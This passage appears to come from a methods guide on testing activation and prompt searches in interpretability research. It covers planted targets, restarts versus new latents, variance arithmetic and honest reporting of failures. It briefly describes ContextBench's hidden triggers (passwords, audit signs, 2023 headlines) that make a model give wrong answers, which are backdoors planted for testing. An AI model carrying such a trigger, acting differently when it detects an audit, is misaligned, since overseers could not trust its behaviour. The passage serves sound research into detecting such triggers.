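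Experimenters can reduce this problem by planting targets of several kinds. The hidden triggers in *ContextBench* include passwords of different lengths, signs of an audit and news headlines from 2023. If the search has a high recovery rate for every kind, it is less likely to miss an unknown target. If the rate varies widely between kinds, the experimenter should report a range of probabilities. In either case, there may still be a kind of solution that nobody thought to plant and that the search would miss.

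Some targets, such as steered activations, may have only an approximate match. To test a search for such a target, an experimenter could take the activation of a known input and add a small vector, say of length 0.1. The known input's activation is then 0.1 from the target, so a search that ends at a distance of 0.5 is 0.4 farther away than the known input. The added vector should resemble the expected mismatch, because a random one might be easier for the search to handle.

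### New targets or more restarts

For a claim about one latent, such as that no prompt activates it strongly, restarts on that latent are more useful than searches on others. For a claim about a whole layer, new targets usually help more. Suppose an experimenter runs R searches on each of T randomly chosen latents and averages the results. The variance of the average is

σ_b² / T + σ_w² / (TR)

where σ_b is the standard deviation between latents and σ_w is the standard deviation between searches on the same latent. With a fixed total of TR searches, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as T grows.

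For example, suppose σ_b is 0.3, σ_w is 0.2, and there is enough compute for 60 searches. One search on each of 60 latents gives a standard error of about 0.05, while ten searches on each of 6 latents give about 0.13.

This calculation concerns the average result of a single search. Using more latents doesn't remove the bias from local optima, because a single search will often stop below a latent's maximum. A practical compromise is to search once on most latents and restart many times on a random subset, to estimate how far the single searches fall short of the maximum.

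Restarting the search doesn't help when the target is unreachable, as (1, 1) was in the example above. Testing the search on a planted target of the same kind is more informative, because success there suggests that the original target may be unreachable.

### When a new target changes the question

An experimenter whose search keeps failing may switch to an easier target. This can be reasonable, but the result then answers a different question.

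| Original target | New target | What the new result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The highest activation of a unit | A moderate activation | What can excite the unit moderately |
| A steered activation | The nearest activation that a prompt produces | How close a prompt can come |
| A latent on which the search failed | A similar latent | What activates the similar latent |
| A model's wrong answers | An internal direction linked to them | What activates that direction |

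The last row is the hidden-trigger experiment in *ContextBench*, where finding the internal direction required examples of the trigger.

Replacing failed targets can also distort a success rate. Suppose a search succeeds on 60 per cent of latents, and an experimenter replaces every failure with a new latent until there are 50 successes. About 33 latents will have failed by then. If the published results contain only the 50 successes, readers will think the search always works. Experimenters should settle the list of targets before they start and report every failure.

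Optimising for an easier target first does no harm if the experimenter scores the final result on the original target. For a hidden trigger, this means running the model on each prompt that activates the internal direction and checking whether the model gives wrong answers.
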